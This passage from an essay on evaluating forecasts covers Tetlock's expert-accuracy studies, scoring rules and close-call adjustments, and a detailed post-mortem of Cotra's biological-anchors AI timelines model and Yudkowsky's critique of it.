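Tetlock and his colleagues try this out on their own 25-year data. Sceptics can object that the proliferation questions were easy, since any attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden. The meliorists should then ask which questions were hard. The experts did better whether the researchers counted only the three self-declared nuclear powers, added Iran, or also added Iraq, Syria and Libya. A sceptic who kept blaming easy questions would score high on Threat Deflection. A sceptic who replied that proliferation was only one subject in one period, and helped design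 a broader study, would score high on Generativity.

Meliorists have to explain why experts on borders did no better than anyone else. The rushed conditions are a poor explanation, because the non-experts were rushed too. A better one is that the science of proliferation is further developed than that of borders. This still explains away the finding, but it becomes useful if meliorists name other subjects with well-developed theories and say how large the experts' advantage should be in each.

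Tetlock and his colleagues admit that the grades are subjective. Reviewers may disagree about whether a line of research shows Generativity or is a fishing expedition. Each school could also choose questions that suit it. They propose that each school nominate hard but fair questions for the other, so that the biases roughly cancel.

Meliorists could take a further risk by predicting how fast accuracy fades. Tetlock and his colleagues fitted curves to the 5-, 10- and 25-year scores and extended them. On these curves, forecasts about borders become no better than chance just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts still do much better than chance at 100. Three time ranges are weak evidence for projections that long. The researchers also never asked for 50-year forecasts about borders, so someone would have to start collecting them now to test the prediction.

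### What an absence is worth

Suppose one school gives an event a 30% chance of happening within ten years and another gives it 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first school by 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. An observer who began with equal confidence in both schools would become 86% confident in the first if the event happened, but only 58% confident in the second if it did not.

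Several absences are stronger evidence than one. If the schools gave the same probabilities for five independent events and none happened, the evidence would favour the second school by (0.95/0.70)⁵, or about 4.6 to 1. It would take six such absences to outweigh one occurrence.

For a one-off event such as a singularity, those five absences have to come from five successive decades. Even if the first school kept its forecast at 30% for each new decade, the observer would need fifty years to become 82% confident in the second. Nuclear war raises the same problem. Tetlock and his colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%, so that outcome is only 3.6 times as likely if the risk is negligible.

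A school of thought can look accurate by dismissing every rare disaster, since it will be right nearly every time. The Brier score does little to discourage this. If a disaster happens, the penalty is 0.98 for someone who gave it 1% and 0.81 for someone who gave it 10%. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks. It equals −ln(*f*) when an event with forecast *f* happens, which gives 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 2.3 for the 10% one. This score penalizes the school heavily for a disaster it misses, but that deters only people who expect someone to score their forecasts after the disaster.

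Rival schools usually learn more by betting on many separate events or on quantities they can measure every year. If one side expects AI software to become 30% more efficient annually and the other expects 200%, a few years of good data should show which forecast is closer.

### Histories that nearly happened

A forecaster who loses a bet can say that the event nearly happened, and sometimes this is fair. Tetlock and his colleagues check whether a result depends on luck with *close-call adjustments*, which rescore the forecasts as if history had gone differently. When people dispute what did happen, a *controversy adjustment* rescores the forecasts using a different account of it. For example, treating India as a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests left the five-year scores unchanged.

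In 2022 the researchers consulted colleagues about which alternative histories had been plausible. They considered worlds in which Pakistan, India or North Korea had not become a declared nuclear power, or in which any of nine other countries had. Only a nuclear Iran seemed at least moderately plausible, and it would have slightly increased the experts' advantage. In the border questions, supposing that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded did not give the experts a significant advantage or disadvantage.

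The same adjustment can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, a rival gives it 10%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.01, where lower is better. The first forecaster then persuades a judge that the event had an even chance, so the judge averages the scores each forecast would get if the event happened and if it didn't. The scores become 0.34 and 0.41, which puts the first forecaster ahead. Any agreed chance above 45%, halfway between the two forecasts, would reverse the ranking. The judge is then comparing the forecasts with an opinion about the odds instead of with what happened.

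Adjusting forecasters' scores for close calls is harder to abuse if the adjustment works in both directions. Forecasters who claim credit for predicted events that nearly happened should also lose some credit for correct predictions that nearly failed. Whoever chooses the close calls should not know whose score they will improve. Defenders of a failed AI forecast can always say that more funding or fewer rules would have brought a breakthrough sooner, but forecasters can state such conditions at the start. For example, if they think a ban might delay human-level AI, they can give the probability of a ban and a separate forecast for a world without one.

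### The biological-anchors model

Cotra's model of AI timelines is a good case for these methods because she showed so much of her working. Cotra (2020) circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for feedback as a work in progress while at Open Philanthropy. The model forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, it treats computing power as a key bottleneck. It estimates how much computing power developers would need to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when they could obtain that much.

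Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology, her "anchors":

- the computation a human brain performs while growing up
- the computation all animals' brains performed over the course of evolution
- the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, with separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks
- the computation needed to train a network with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

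She combined these into one distribution. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that she gave the brain-sized networks 65% of the weight, with 15% for short tasks, 30% for medium and 20% for long.

The other half of the model forecasts the price of computing, how much companies will spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computing needed. Together these determine the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the model, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

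A simplified version of the calculation is:

years to wait = log(computing required ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, which is 12 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, it will reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. (Cotra's median was later, partly because her full model used a wide range of requirements.) If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the date is only about five and a half years later, whereas overestimating the growth rate adds to the delay every year.

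### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that Cotra's method would fail whatever numbers she used, because brains and computers use resources too differently to predict one from the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing their computing power was no better and seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute.

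He also argued that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, because it was based on the best methods of 2020 and researchers keep learning how to build AI with less computing. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the computing needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky suspected that such an uncertain parameter let the model produce whatever date seemed reasonable. The model's median date was about thirty years away, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that AI is always predicted to be that far off.

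He then applied the assumed rate to the past. It seemed to imply that a programmer limited to the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing. He thought this absurd, though he admitted he might be misapplying the model.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended the attention to hardware. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thought computing had probably contributed more to progress. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, cited evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. But software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because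 old chess programs could make little use of the extra computing power.

Christiano's example supports both sides. Hardware drove much of the progress, as Cotra assumed, but the value of better algorithms depends on the level of performance one is trying to reach. The rate of algorithmic progress on an easy task may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a hard one.

### Which numbers were wrong

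Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared its parameters, and those of a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data:

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Computing power used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

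(The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by 1.3.) Part of the gap in computing power arose because Cotra left out the trend towards longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error. In the simplified calculation, correcting only the figure for algorithms moves the date from 2042 to 2033, and correcting everything moves it to 2032.

Because Cotra explained where her figure came from, readers can trace the error further. Her main source, the study of an easy image-recognition task, found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 68% gain in efficiency each year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-defined task faster than something nobody had built. With the original 68%, the simplified calculation would have given 2038. Her adjustment therefore explains about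 four years of the error, and the unsuitable source about five more.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things, although his main objection was about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later said that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and criticised her for using single values instead of ranges. Alexander thinks ranges might have shown in advance how much depended on the rate of algorithmic progress.

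The replacement figure is disputed too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put the gain at roughly three- to fourfold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computing needed to match a level AI has already reached. Even the 16-fold figure gives a date of about 2027 in the simplified calculation.

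Cotra's headline forecast has not failed by the usual standard, because 2052 has not arrived. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible by comparing it with what informed people now expect. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, which also allows AI to speed up its own development, the date for full automation of the economy moved only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, he also had to estimate how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. That estimate lowered the amount of computing needed, which is the part of the model that nobody can check yet. Alexander notes that 2030 matches the current mood, but this is weak evidence because the mood could be wrong.

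In Lakatos's terms, Crox changed two auxiliary assumptions and kept the core, which is that effective compute determines when AI arrives. He took the new growth rates from measurements, so that change is well supported. His estimate of automation has much weaker support. He admitted that it was hard to base on data, and a different guess would have given a different date. The correction will be progressive if the revised model makes new predictions that come true, and a date of 2030 is soon enough to check.

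### A precise failure and a vague success

Yudkowsky's view has held up better than Cotra's median. He expected AGI before 2050 because he thought either the existing approach would succeed early or researchers would find a better one. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, even though no new approach has appeared and progress has come mostly from scaling up the old one. But the argument allowed for both outcomes, so neither could reveal a flaw in it. Yudkowsky also gave few numbers, apart from a half-serious even bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

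Cotra's model failed, but people learned more from it than from the claim that timing is unpredictable. Davidson added a feedback loop to the model, and Crox replaced its growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of the model's parameters with forecasts from the persuasion tournament, so people who rejected Cotra's conclusion could still supply numbers for her calculation. Nobody could have done this with the claim that timing is unpredictable. The post-mortem also showed researchers that they needed better measurements of algorithmic progress.

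Before it was corrected, however, Cotra's model may have misled people more than Yudkowsky's vague view did. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate, and Alexander expected the report to influence millions of dollars in funding. Anyone who planned around the 2050s may have too little time left, whereas someone who accepted Yudkowsky's view would have prepared for an earlier, unspecified date. An explicit model is therefore most useful to people who treat its numbers as provisional, and a funder with only one decision to make may not benefit from a later correction.

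Stating the separate estimates behind a forecast is useful even when two forecasts agree. Tetlock and his colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would be a nuclear power by 2007. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other gave it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so both get the same poor Brier score of 0.67. But the first person understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime. Multiplying the better estimate from each gives 81%.

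### Five criteria and how to game them

These cases, together with the growth models of an intelligence explosion, support five criteria for judging research whose main predictions are still open:

| What to look for | Why it helps | How to game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers record their claims, with dates and probabilities | Others can score them without relying on memory | Make many forecasts and advertise the successes, or record only safe ones | A complete public list, scored against a baseline |
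| They expose the parameters behind a conclusion | Others can replace one number and keep the rest | Choose the date first, then adjust the least certain parameter to fit | A range and a source for each number, fixed before anyone calculates the date |
| They locate their errors | The next model can avoid them | Blame a minor assumption to protect the core | A post-mortem by outsiders, and a new prediction from the corrected model |
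| They drop predictions and arguments that fail | A result has changed what they believe | Give up claims that nobody cared about, or move a deadline and call it an update | A statement in advance of which results would count against the core |
| They use their rivals' results | Opponents look for faults that supporters overlook | Cite rivals only when they agree, or answer only the weakest | Critics who can confirm that the researchers have described their views fairly |

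A group could meet all five criteria and still be wrong, since they concern how people work. Cotra met the first two unusually well in 2020, yet her growth rate was far too low. Yudkowsky met them poorly and was probably closer on the date. Better documentation alone is therefore not enough reason to plan around one side's date today. The criteria are a better guide to whose mistakes others will be able to find.

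A published list of parameters deserves less weight than the abandonment of a prominent claim. Anyone can publish a list, and a long one may make a guess look more rigorous than it is. Giving up a prominent claim is harder because opponents will quote the admission. A reader can ask a school for the last important belief it abandoned because of a result, then check whether its earlier publications defended that belief. If they didn't, the school lost nothing by abandoning it.
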